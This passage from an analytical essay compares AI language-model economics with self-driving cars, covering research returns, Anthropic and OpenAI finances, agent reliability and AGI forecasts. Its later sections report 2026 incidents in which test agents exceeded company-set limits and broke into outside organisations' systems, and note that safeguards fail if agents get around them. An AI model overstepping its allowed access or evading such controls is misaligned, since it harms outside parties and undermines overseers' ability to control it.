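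- λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many people find twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they find only 41% more, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.
- A is the stock of ideas that people have already found.
- φ (phi) measures how that stock affects new work. If φ is positive, old discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, the easy ideas have gone and the rest are harder.
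- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall scale. It is larger in a field where discoveries come easily.

A larger budget raises L, so λ determines what the money buys in the short run. The equation models ideas as a smooth flow, which suits a field like chip-making, where progress comes from thousands of small improvements. It is less suitable when progress depends on one discovery.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with its results, using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It finds that keeping up this rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before. At that rate, a company with a fixed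 research staff would see its rate of improvement decline steadily. The paper finds the same pattern in crop yields and in the treatment of cancer and heart disease.

One reply is that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that chips are now about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, and says it is no surprise that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than going from one to two. An OECD essay makes the same point with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, so the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues had largely conceded this in a 2017 draft, where they said a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder.

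The better measure depends on what people need. An extra bushel of corn is worth about the same whatever the starting yield, so the absolute gain is the useful measure. For driving software, the percentage is the useful measure, because reliability is counted in nines (99.9%, 99.99% and so on).

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object on different grounds. They counted patents, which measure inventions more directly than economic growth does, and found no general decline in patents for a given research effort. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the average firm's patents per research dollar have risen by about 50% since 1977, though the data vary too much to be sure of an increase. Firms also produce three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning patents whose wording differs from earlier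 ones and resembles later ones. On this view, firms still find ideas but have become worse at turning them into growth, perhaps because better firms find it harder to take customers from weaker ones.

This is a serious objection to claims about the whole economy. But firms' reasons for patenting can change over forty years, so a patent may not represent as much invention as it used to. The objection is also weaker for Moore's law, because transistor density is a physical measurement that doesn't depend on market share. For a company trying to improve one well-defined technology, the finding that each step takes more effort than the last seems fairly safe.

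### Fifteen years of work with ten times the effort

Suppose a project would take 15 years at its normal level of effort. Five of those years are serial steps, such as waiting for trial results or regulators. The other ten years are divisible work, and λ is 0.5. If effort rises k-fold, the project takes

5 + 10 / k^λ

years. With ten times the effort, the divisible work goes 3.16 times as fast and takes 3.2 years. The whole project takes 8.2 years, while someone who simply divided 15 by 10 would expect 1.5. The divisible work also costs 3.2 times as much as before, because ten times as many people work on it for about a third of the time. The fastest path in the 1976 fusion plan had the same drawback.

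Changing λ to 1, so that extra people never duplicate each other's work, gives the right-hand column:

| Effort | Years if λ = 0.5 | Years if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15 | 15 |
| Double | 12.1 | 10 |
| Tenfold | 8.2 | 6 |
| Hundredfold | 6 | 5.1 |

Even if the work can be divided perfectly, ten times the effort cuts the time by only 60%. No budget can reduce it below five years unless the money removes a serial step, as Operation Warp Speed did by paying for factories before the vaccine trials had finished.

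The example assumes that somebody knows how much work remains. If the project depends on a discovery, one can only estimate the chance of finishing by a given date. Suppose that at normal effort the discovery would take 20 years on average and is equally likely to come in any year until it is made. The chance of making it within five years is 22%. Tenfold effort with λ at 0.5 cuts the average wait to 6.3 years and raises that chance to 55%. That may well be worth the money, but there is still a one-in-five chance of waiting more than ten years. A government that spent ten times as much and promised the discovery within five years would have a 45% chance of missing its deadline.

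### Telling the two apart in advance

An observer could have looked for three signs before the money was spent. If planners can list the remaining steps, the obstacle is probably building. The same is true if a smaller version already works, and if specialists think the goal is feasible on the proposed schedule. Judged roughly, and with hindsight, the five programmes looked like this at the start:

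| Programme | Could planners list the steps? | Did a smaller version work? | Did specialists think it feasible? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | No | No | Mostly | Building |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes, a crewed orbit of the Earth | Mostly | Building |
| Human Genome Project | Mostly | Yes, the genomes of viruses | Many doubted it | Building |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Yes, similar vaccines in early trials | Divided | Building |
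| War on cancer | No | Yes, for a few cancers | Many doubted it | Finding |

The list of steps was misleading for the bomb, and a working smaller version was misleading for both the bomb and cancer. The cancer case is more instructive because, as Rhoads recalled, recent progress against leukaemia and Hodgkin's disease had generated much of the enthusiasm for the 1971 law. That progress was real, but it didn't show how to treat other cancers, just as a good test ride doesn't show that a car can handle rare situations.

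Specialists' doubts are hard to interpret. Researchers who argue against more money for their own field act against their interests, which makes Spiegelman's warning more credible. But according to NHGRI, biomedical researchers were also deeply sceptical of projects on the scale of the genome project, which then finished early. DeVita was sceptical of the war on cancer in 1971 but later changed his mind, according to AARP.

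Overall, the three signs were misleading in about a third of cases. Going with the majority of them would have given the right answer for four of the five programmes and the wrong one for the bomb. Guessing "building" every time would have done just as well, because four of these famous programmes were mostly building problems. A list that included more failures would be a fairer test.

Self-driving cars in 2015 showed the same pattern as cancer research in 1971. Nobody could list the remaining work, a passenger had already ridden alone through Austin, and many people in the industry doubted the dates. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public five years later, while there is still no general cure for cancer after more than fifty years. An investor could have learned from these signs not to rely on a date, but could not have told how late the technology would be.

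## Language models: revenue before reliability

Investors can wait longer for a late technology if customers pay for unfinished versions of it. Nobody sells rides in a driverless taxi that drives well only most of the time, but millions of people and companies pay for language models, which write text and computer code, even though the models often make mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

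### A $60 task and a taxi ride

Suppose a company pays an employee $60 an hour, and some piece of work, such as a short program, takes an hour. A language model attempts it for $1 of computing, and the employee spends six minutes checking the result, which costs $6. Half the time the result is right and the company saves $60. Otherwise the employee does the work from scratch, as before. The average gain is

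0.5 × $60 − $6 − $1 = $23

More generally, let p be the chance that the model gets the task right, V the cost of having a person do it, c the cost of checking and m the cost of computing. Then

gain = p × V − c − m

With these costs, the model pays for itself if it is right more than about 12% of the time.

Suppose that robotaxi software causes a $1 million crash once in 10,000 rides. Crashes then cost an average of $100 a ride. If a ride takes 20 minutes of a driver's time, including the trip to the next passenger, and drivers earn $30 an hour, removing the driver saves about $10. The company loses about $90 a ride and breaks even only when crashes become ten times rarer.

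A self-driving car company could keep a safety driver, who would prevent most of the crashes. But a safety driver has to watch the whole ride, so checking costs as much as driving. That makes c equal to V in the formula, so the gain is negative even if the software never makes a mistake.

Software that is right half the time can make money in desk work, because checking a draft takes a fraction of the time needed to write it, and a wrong draft does no harm until somebody uses it. A car acts on its software's mistakes at once, so driving software can lose money even if it is right 9,999 times in 10,000.

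Language models also bring in more revenue with every improvement. In the example, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 60 cents a task, whether the model starts at 50% or 90%. A robotaxi company that goes from one serious failure in 100 rides to one in 10,000 still needs the driver, so it earns nothing extra and someone else has to pay for the work.

### When checking costs too much

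The $23 gain depends on the employee checking the work in six minutes, noticing every error and having something useful to do with the time saved.

At $1 a minute, the gain falls to zero when checking takes 29 minutes. If checking takes longer, it is cheaper for the employee to do the work without the model. Even a perfect model saves nothing if checking takes 59 minutes. Programmers can often check code quickly by running automated tests. A legal memo is harder to check, because any of its citations might be invented, and a careful checker may have to read every source.

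If the model is wrong half the time and the employee overlooks one wrong answer in 20, then 2.5% of all tasks go out wrong. The gain disappears once each of these mistakes costs $920 on top of redoing the work. Skipping the check saves $6 per task but lets every wrong answer through, so at the same error rate it pays only if a mistake costs less than $12.

The length of the task also affects what partial reliability is worth. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates their "time horizons", the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%.

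At $60 an hour, if checking takes a tenth as long as the work, the longer task gains the customer about $116 and the shorter one about $19, before computing costs. So a customer who can check quickly may do better by giving the model long tasks that it often fails. A customer who can't check at all needs a success rate far above 80%. Extending METR's curve to a 99% success rate gives a task length of about seven seconds, but this goes well beyond what METR measured, and a few faulty test questions could distort it badly.

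These estimates are a year old and very uncertain. By May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. Most of those tasks are software problems that a program can score, which makes them easier to check than much office work.

### What customers pay

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both give their revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year rather than revenue booked over a year. Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from unnamed people and press reports of what it told investors.

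| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss for the quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion, on an adjusted measure |
| Run rate, end of September | About $71 billion | About $50 billion |
| Latest run rate | About $81 billion, end of October | About $50 billion, end of November |
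| Basis | Company filing | Unnamed people and press reports |

Anthropic's quarterly results come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and its run rates from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's revenue comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its loss and September run rate from Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

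Run rates are easy to get wrong. Earlier in the autumn, reports put OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors had started from $40 billion, a figure calculated by Anthropic's method, and added the 70% growth OpenAI had told them about.

When a cloud company resells their models, OpenAI counts only its own share of the sale as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full amount, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If a customer paid $100 and the reseller kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI companies training their models on Claude's answers.

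About $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the nine months was an accounting charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors held notes that they could exchange for shares. When the company's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss for Anthropic even though it spends no cash.

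OpenAI is losing money on its operations. Customers paid for a little under half of its costs in the third quarter, probably in part because most of its users pay nothing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. OpenAI has to buy computing for all its users. Even so, revenue covers a much larger share of costs at OpenAI than at Alphabet's Other Bets, the division that includes Waymo, where it covered about 15% in the same quarter.

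### More code, few more releases

High revenue shows that customers expect to benefit, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

This is roughly what one would expect if writing code were only part of the job. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while design, review and testing take as long as before. The whole job then becomes 1.3 times as fast, which matches the 30%. The flat downloads are harder to explain this way. Perhaps users take time to find new software, or the extra releases weren't worth much.

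An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as editing files or sending messages. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

These results are compatible with a real gain of $23 a task, because the customer saves 24 minutes of an employee's time and pays $1 for computing. The saved time becomes profit only if the company gets more work done or pays for fewer hours. Some customers may also be paying to experiment, and their spending could fall if profits don't follow. However, NDTV Profit reports that about 250 customers have each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic over the past year, which is a lot to spend on an experiment.

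### From revenue to computing and back

Revenue affects the speed of progress because AI companies use it to buy the computing that produces better models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that only $2.38 billion of this was spent serving paying customers, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Revenue was $16.29 billion, so after paying to run the models for its customers, Anthropic had about 85 cents left of each dollar, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

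Anthropic charges many customers by how much text its models read and write. It uses part of the income to train a model that gets more tasks right or can do longer ones, which raises p or V in the formula. More tasks are then worth giving to the model, so customers buy more. A robotaxi company that still needs safety drivers can't do this, because improving the car doesn't bring in more money. Ford, General Motors and Uber had to fund their programmes from other income or investors' money, and eventually stopped.

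A shortage of computing power also limits sales directly. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience that the company was short of computing power because it had planned for tenfold growth a year and saw 80-fold annualised growth in the first quarter.

Anthropic also uses Claude to develop Claude. According to company figures published in Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Elsewhere, releases have not increased as much as code, which is a good reason not to read this as 45 times the progress.

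The loop has a delay, because Anthropic buys much of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, as demand outgrew the capacity it had ordered. If demand grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, the delay will hurt the company instead, because the computing it has ordered will still arrive.

Customers have so far paid for most of Anthropic's spending. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger thezvi, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion. It had therefore used about $9.4 billion of investors' money in total, slightly less than Cruise used, and Cruise never earned much from fares.

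### Commitments far above revenue

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $451.6 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year, compared with an October run rate of $81 billion.

Anthropic's revenue and obligations are closer over the next year. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027. Partner fees and marketing took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and at that share the October run rate would leave about $66 billion before salaries. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would fall short, though it could cover the gap for a few years from its cash and the more than $100 billion it raised in November.

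Anthropic can also cancel some of its computing orders. According to Tom's Hardware, it can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to justify these commitments, and that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearly saturated. In the example above, a customer would pay at most $24 for an attempt at a $60 task. If Anthropic charged $8, it would need 37.5 billion tasks to earn $300 billion a year, equal to a year's work for about 20 million people paid $60 an hour. That seems possible if the models become useful across most office work, but probably not if they sell mainly to programmers.

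Recent growth figures don't show whether demand is saturating. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.9 billion between the first and second quarters and by $5.4 billion between the second and third. But its run rate rose 14% in October, and three months at that pace would give 48% growth, about the same as in the third quarter. OpenAI's run rate didn't grow in October or November.

Outside investors are paying for much of the expansion in the meantime. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that $34.5 billion of debt will finance more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom backs $30 billion of it. Goldman Sachs does not expect Anthropic to generate positive cash flow over a full year before 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

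Some of the investors are also suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing, resell Claude and compete with it. If a supplier's investment comes back to it as payment for chips, both companies can look healthier than their customers' demand would justify. Anthropic earns too much from its nearly 12,000 large customers for this arrangement to explain everything, but the arrangement does make the valuations weaker evidence than the sales.

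### Driving also sold before it was reliable

Carmakers have sold partly reliable driving software for years, which is one objection to the contrast with robotaxis. Tesla told investors in January 2026 that it had about 1.1 million paying customers for FSD, its supervised driving software, and that about 70% had bought it outright. At the American price of $99 a month, the other 330,000 would bring in about $390 million a year. If all 1.1 million paid monthly, revenue would be about $1.3 billion a year.

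That is substantial revenue, and it comes with recordings Tesla can use for training, so Tesla has had its own feedback loop. Ford and General Motors also turned to driver assistance when they stopped funding driverless cars.

But the income is small compared with the $17 billion that Anthropic took in a single quarter. Most of the value of driving software comes only when nobody has to check it, because a driver who has to watch the road gets comfort from FSD but no free time. At 11,000 miles a year and 25 mph, an average driver spends 440 hours a year in the car. If that time were worth $10 an hour, fully driverless software would be worth $4,400 a year, nearly four times the $1,188 subscription.

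So partly reliable driving systems earned some revenue, but not enough to cover the full cost of development. Even with this income, Tesla started driverless rides more than five years after Waymo. More revenue might have helped, but Tesla was not short of money.

### When nobody checks the agent

A stronger objection is that the desk example depends on a person checking the work. AI companies increasingly sell agents, and an agent saves the most labour when nobody watches it. The $6 check in the example is then equivalent to the safety driver's wage.

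An agent that takes many steps can also fail at any of them. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. At 99.9% a step, that rises to 90%. Agents that test their own work do better, but they can correct only the errors their tests reveal.

Dropping a $6 check pays only if the error rate times the cost of an error is less than $6:

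| Cost of an error nobody catches | Highest error rate at which dropping the check pays |
|---|---|
| $12 | 1 in 2 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 167 |
| $100,000 | 1 in about 17,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in about 170,000 |

A wrong label on an invoice may belong near the top of the table, and a deleted customer database near the bottom. For the most expensive errors, the agent needs to be about as reliable as the taxi, which broke even at one crash in 100,000 rides. As with the taxi, a company can't confirm such a low error rate from a few thousand successful jobs.

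Companies that use agents do have options that operators of self-driving cars lack. They can let an agent work on a copy of the data, undo its changes, or require a person's approval before it spends money or deletes anything. These safeguards can sit outside the agent, so unlike Waymo's remote assistance, they don't depend on the system recognising that it is in trouble. But they work only if the agent can't get around them, and in several tests in 2026 agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic lists this risk first among the 88 in its filing, warning that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

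According to Business Today, OpenAI dropped its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model did not meet its safety standards. OpenAI can keep selling its older models while it works on the problem, whereas Cruise had nothing else to sell when California suspended its permits.

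## What forecasters of general AI have drawn from self-driving

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work a person can. Nobody knows how long it will take to build, so forecasters look for comparable cases, often self-driving. Some conclude that AGI is further off than it looks. Others think self-driving should change a forecast only slightly, or that cars faced obstacles language models don't. A few are more interested in how fast robotaxis spread once they worked.

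### The gap between a demo and a product

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AI agents would take about a decade to become something you could employ like an intern. He based the figure on intuition from about 15 years of watching other people's AI forecasts, shaped in part by his five years working on Tesla's cars. He argued that when failure has severe consequences, the product comes long after the demo. He put serious software in the same category as driving because a single mistake can expose hundreds of millions of people's Social Security numbers.

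Patel suggested that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. A coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make one much sooner because it writes code so fast. At the 45-fold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reports, an engineer produces seven years of 2024 output in about eight weeks.

Karpathy also said that self-driving was not finished, and would not be until people no longer needed a driving licence. He suspected that Waymo had only moved its drivers "somewhere where you can't see them", though he said he didn't know the details. But Waymo has one remote assistant on duty for about 43 cars, so it has removed most of the people it would need as safety drivers.

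Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the same comparison in a 2023 interview published by Patel as *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take, and that he kept himself grounded by thinking about Tesla's cars, which looked as if they could do everything but were still far from reliable. He said language models might be in a similar position. He thought it unlikely that the models would have little economic value by 2030, but said that if they did, the reason would be that people still had to "double-check everything".

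People do still have to check, but Anthropic's sales show that they find the models worth paying for anyway.

### An argument from the missing robotaxi

In *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Bouchard (2023) argued that AI should master driving well before AGI arrives, because driving seems much easier than doing everything a person can do. Bouchard asked how likely it is that, if AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035, nobody would have built a Level 5 car, one that can drive wherever a person can, by 2023.

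The strength of the argument depends almost entirely on how likely it was that there would be no Level 5 car in 2023 if AGI was coming by 2035. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and thought there was a 95% chance of having no Level 5 car in 2023 if AGI was not coming by then. If the chance of having no such car was only 20% when AGI was coming, its absence would cut the forecast from 40% to 12%. If that chance was 80%, the forecast would fall only to 36%.

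In a reply to the post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to prefer the higher figure. The end of 2035 was 12 years away, and 12 years earlier neural networks had been a minor area of AI research. He argued that a new branch of AI could grow from almost nothing in that time, so the state of driving software in 2023 was weak evidence about 2035.

Bouchard also listed six reasons why the argument might fail and rated each one:

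| Why driving might lag even if AGI is near | Rating in 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving itself may need something close to AGI | Highly plausible | Driverless taxis work without it, but only in limited areas |
| AI may improve so fast that AGI follows Level 5 closely | Moderately plausible | Coding agents improved sharply within months; there is still no Level 5 car |
| Driving software may lack enough data | Fairly implausible | Tesla had the data and still started driverless rides more than five years after Waymo |
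| Robotics may be too hard for general AI, or not matter to it | Highly implausible | Little either way |
| A car can't carry a big enough computer | The most plausible | On-board computers are good enough for many city streets |
| Driving software can't learn by trial and error | Somewhat plausible | Simulators allow some practice, but not with real road users |

In later posts Bouchard took a harder line, writing that if AGI were imminent there was no plausible reason for driving to remain unsolved. Bouchard thought Tesla's method of learning from a huge fleet had failed, and ridiculed a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would be writing 90% of code by the end of 2025. Tesla began carrying passengers with no employee in the car in January 2026, and Anthropic says Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its own code in September 2026. Bouchard was right that the 90% prediction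 would miss its date, but for Anthropic's own code it was less than a year late, a much smaller miss than those of predictions about driverless cars.

### Why Christiano changed his mind only a little

Christiano, who lost his bets on robotaxis in ten cities, thought the loss justified trusting sceptics slightly more. He agreed that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is big, and expected to find it throughout machine learning. But he thought it a mistake to conclude that reliability problems would delay most other uses of AI.

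One of his reasons is that driving depends on vigilance to an unusual degree. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the skill lies in avoiding mistakes during the rare dangerous ones. A software engineer can think before acting and write tests to catch errors. The exceptional moments that matter in engineering are more often chances to do something good than dangers to avoid.

He also doubted that driving is the easier problem. People evolved to see and react quickly, so these abilities feel effortless to us, but they may be harder for a machine than science or engineering. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Comparing coding agents with Waymo's cars isn't a fair test of his view. Agents now write most of Anthropic's code while the cars keep driving into closed freeway lanes, which seems to support him, but engineers can check the code before anyone uses it. Driving may be ahead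 of coding when neither is supervised, since Waymo completes 500,000 rides a week.

Christiano's last reason is that experts disagreed with his two forecasts in opposite directions. The driving engineers he knew thought a 30% chance of self-driving in ten cities by 2023 was too high. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert, and the AGI researchers he most respected thought this was too low. He had also spent thousands of hours on the AI question, compared with 10 to 20 on driving.

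The experts do differ in this way, but the AI researchers' optimism is weaker evidence than the driving engineers' doubts. The engineers doubted their own employers' plans, whereas AI researchers gain money and status if people expect AGI soon. Christiano also chose which researchers to respect, probably in part because they reasoned as he did.

### Limits that language models escape

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI, argued in *AGI is easier than robotaxis* (2023) that people assume AGI must be harder than driving because it is more exciting. He called the post a hot take written in an hour and toned it down after criticism, but it makes the clearest case that self-driving cars faced obstacles specific to them.

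The first handicap is that the network has to run on a computer in the car. Kokotajlo estimated that a network with ten times as many parameters would add tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a Tesla, whereas a company can enlarge a language model by buying more chips for a data centre. He doubted that any network small enough to run in a Tesla could ever drive as well as a person.

For a robotaxi, though, even an extra $30,000 would add only about 90 cents a ride, so a company that believed a bigger computer was all it needed could have paid for one. Small networks have also done better than he expected, at least on mapped or mild-weather city streets, although nobody has shown that Tesla's are as safe as a human driver.

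The second handicap Kokotajlo identified for self-driving cars is that their mistakes have serious consequences. If cars and people bounced off each other as in a video game, he argued, robotaxis would probably already exist, because passengers would accept a few bumps for a cheaper ride. He also argued that no chatbot would have survived a rule that shut down any that had insulted more than ten users. On his view, companies had to perfect cars before releasing them but could improve chatbots after release. People did pay for language models throughout the years when they were unreliable, which supports his argument.

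He also predicted that AI companies would face less red tape than robotaxi companies. So far he has been right about the United States. Waymo waited nine months between two Californian approvals for its service in San Diego, while companies can sell a language model without approval from any American agency.

Kokotajlo raised the best objection to his own argument. Driving takes a few skills, but a general AI needs many, and some of those are probably harder than anything a driver does. He answered that AI would first take over AI research, which would then speed up everything else.

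### Late, then fast

A more hopeful reading is that driverless cars came late and then multiplied quickly. Karpathy leaned this way in a January 2024 essay. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post had gone further. He noted that Cruise's total mileage was growing tenfold a year and extrapolated to nearly a trillion miles by the end of 2027, which would have put driverless cars almost everywhere in the United States.

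California suspended Cruise's permits a few months after Kokotajlo's post, so Waymo is a better test. Its total driverless miles grew from about 7 million in October 2023 to more than 300 million three years later, multiplying by about 3.5 each year. That is fast, but tenfold annual growth would have brought the total to 7 billion.

Kokotajlo's threshold for robotaxis was a million ordinary rides a day with nobody watching and ready to take over. Cruise's trend made him think the industry might get there in 2025. He withdrew this after reading that Cruise's staff were helping its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise had 1.5 support workers per car. Cruise's chief executive said the mileage figure was how often the cars asked for help, not how often they got it. Waymo now gives about 70,000 rides a day, or 7% of Kokotajlo's threshold. If it went back to doubling every six or seven months,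 it would reach a million a day around the start of 2029, but its weekly rides have barely grown since March 2026.

A working general AI would spread more easily than self-driving cars. Each new robotaxi costs tens of thousands of dollars and each new city takes months, while another copy of a model needs only computing power. When Patel made this point, Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

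Language models, however, have not followed the "late, then fast" order, because customers were already paying for them while they made frequent mistakes. So fast revenue growth is not a sign that the hard part is over for AI, though it would be for robotaxis.

### Karpathy's change of mind

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy said of agents that "they just don't work". In November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and by December he had reversed the proportions, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In a passage that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced in February, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since".

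Karpathy's change of view was smaller than the complete reversal The Decoder describes. He still advised programmers to watch the agents "like a hawk" on code that matters. He reported that they make wrong assumptions, build on them without checking, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He was praising a tool that works under supervision, while his estimate of a decade was for an agent that could replace an employee. Supervised driving software also became useful years before any car could run without a driver.

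But his experience with cars evidently didn't help him foresee the jump. In October he had said agents lacked, among other things, the ability to keep learning after training. In February he credited the change to better quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity. He didn't mention continued learning, so agents apparently became useful without it.

In a later talk, summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can reliably check, because they give training a clearer signal. An automated test can tell a coding model within seconds whether its program works. When a self-driving car narrowly misses a cyclist, no such test marks the manoeuvre as a failure, and the failures that matter most are too rare to practise on. If he is right, progress in coding is weak evidence of progress on work that nobody can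 score quickly, such as judging which research question is worth asking.

### Are the AI companies' pauses like a suspended permit?

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing exceeded the limits the companies had set, and some broke into outside organisations' computers. Both companies paused part of their training and testing while they strengthened their controls.

These pauses and California's suspension of Cruise had similar causes. In each case, a system did something harmful that its developer had meant to prevent, and the developer had to find out why before continuing. Some of that work has to be done in sequence, so even a rich company can't skip it by spending more.

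California made Cruise stop, and Cruise needed the state's permission to start again, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause, could choose when to resume, and kept the income from their older models.

Waymo's decisions to keep its cars away from flooded roads and construction zones are a closer match, because it kept the rest of the service running while it worked on a fix. California imposed the freeway ban after Waymo's own restrictions and software update had failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes, which shows that a voluntary limit can become compulsory. Language models need no equivalent permit that American regulators could withdraw, but repeated failures could lead Congress or the states to require one.

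A pause in training is in one respect more serious than a suspended permit, because it directly delays an AI company's next model, whereas Cruise's engineers could still improve their software without passengers. Some of the pauses lasted only weeks, though, which makes little difference to a forecast measured in years.

The incidents count against Kokotajlo's claim that only a few very rare failures in an AI's work would be catastrophic. He was thinking of a badly worded message or a typo in code, which a person can correct. An agent with internet access can do damage before anyone checks its work. The incidents don't show that such failures are common, since companies run some of these tests to see how far an agent will go.

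### How much work forgives a mistake

Christiano and Karpathy both used software as their example and reached opposite conclusions. Christiano was thinking of an engineer who tests a program before releasing it, while Karpathy was thinking of the released program, where a security hole can hurt millions of people. Both descriptions are accurate, since engineers can fix mistakes while writing code, but mistakes in running code often do harm.

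Nobody has measured what share of paid work is unforgiving of mistakes, and that share grows whenever a company stops checking its agents' work to save on wages.

The lesson from self-driving also depends on how a forecaster defines AGI. Kokotajlo meant a program that could replace any remote worker and outperform the best humans at every important task. Under that definition, the tasks with the least tolerance for error determine when AGI arrives, as rare situations did for self-driving cars, unless AI speeds up its own development first. A forecaster who asks only when AI will be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year can largely ignore those tasks.

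### Can money buy the missing research?

Kokotajlo answered his own objection by arguing that AI would automate AI research. He thought none of the tasks in AI research seemed harder than driving safely, though in the comments he named two possible exceptions, inventing new approaches and knowing which experiments are worth running. Sutskever had told Patel in 2023 that the bottleneck in research was "good ideas, good insights", and that neural networks could help with them.

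If AI research is mostly writing code and running experiments, its pace is limited by its inputs, and AI companies can turn revenue into faster progress. If coding is 36% of a research project, the share used earlier for software releases, speeding it up 45-fold would make the whole project only about 1.5 times as fast, assuming everything else takes as long as before. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take over the other 64%, including the choice of what to study.

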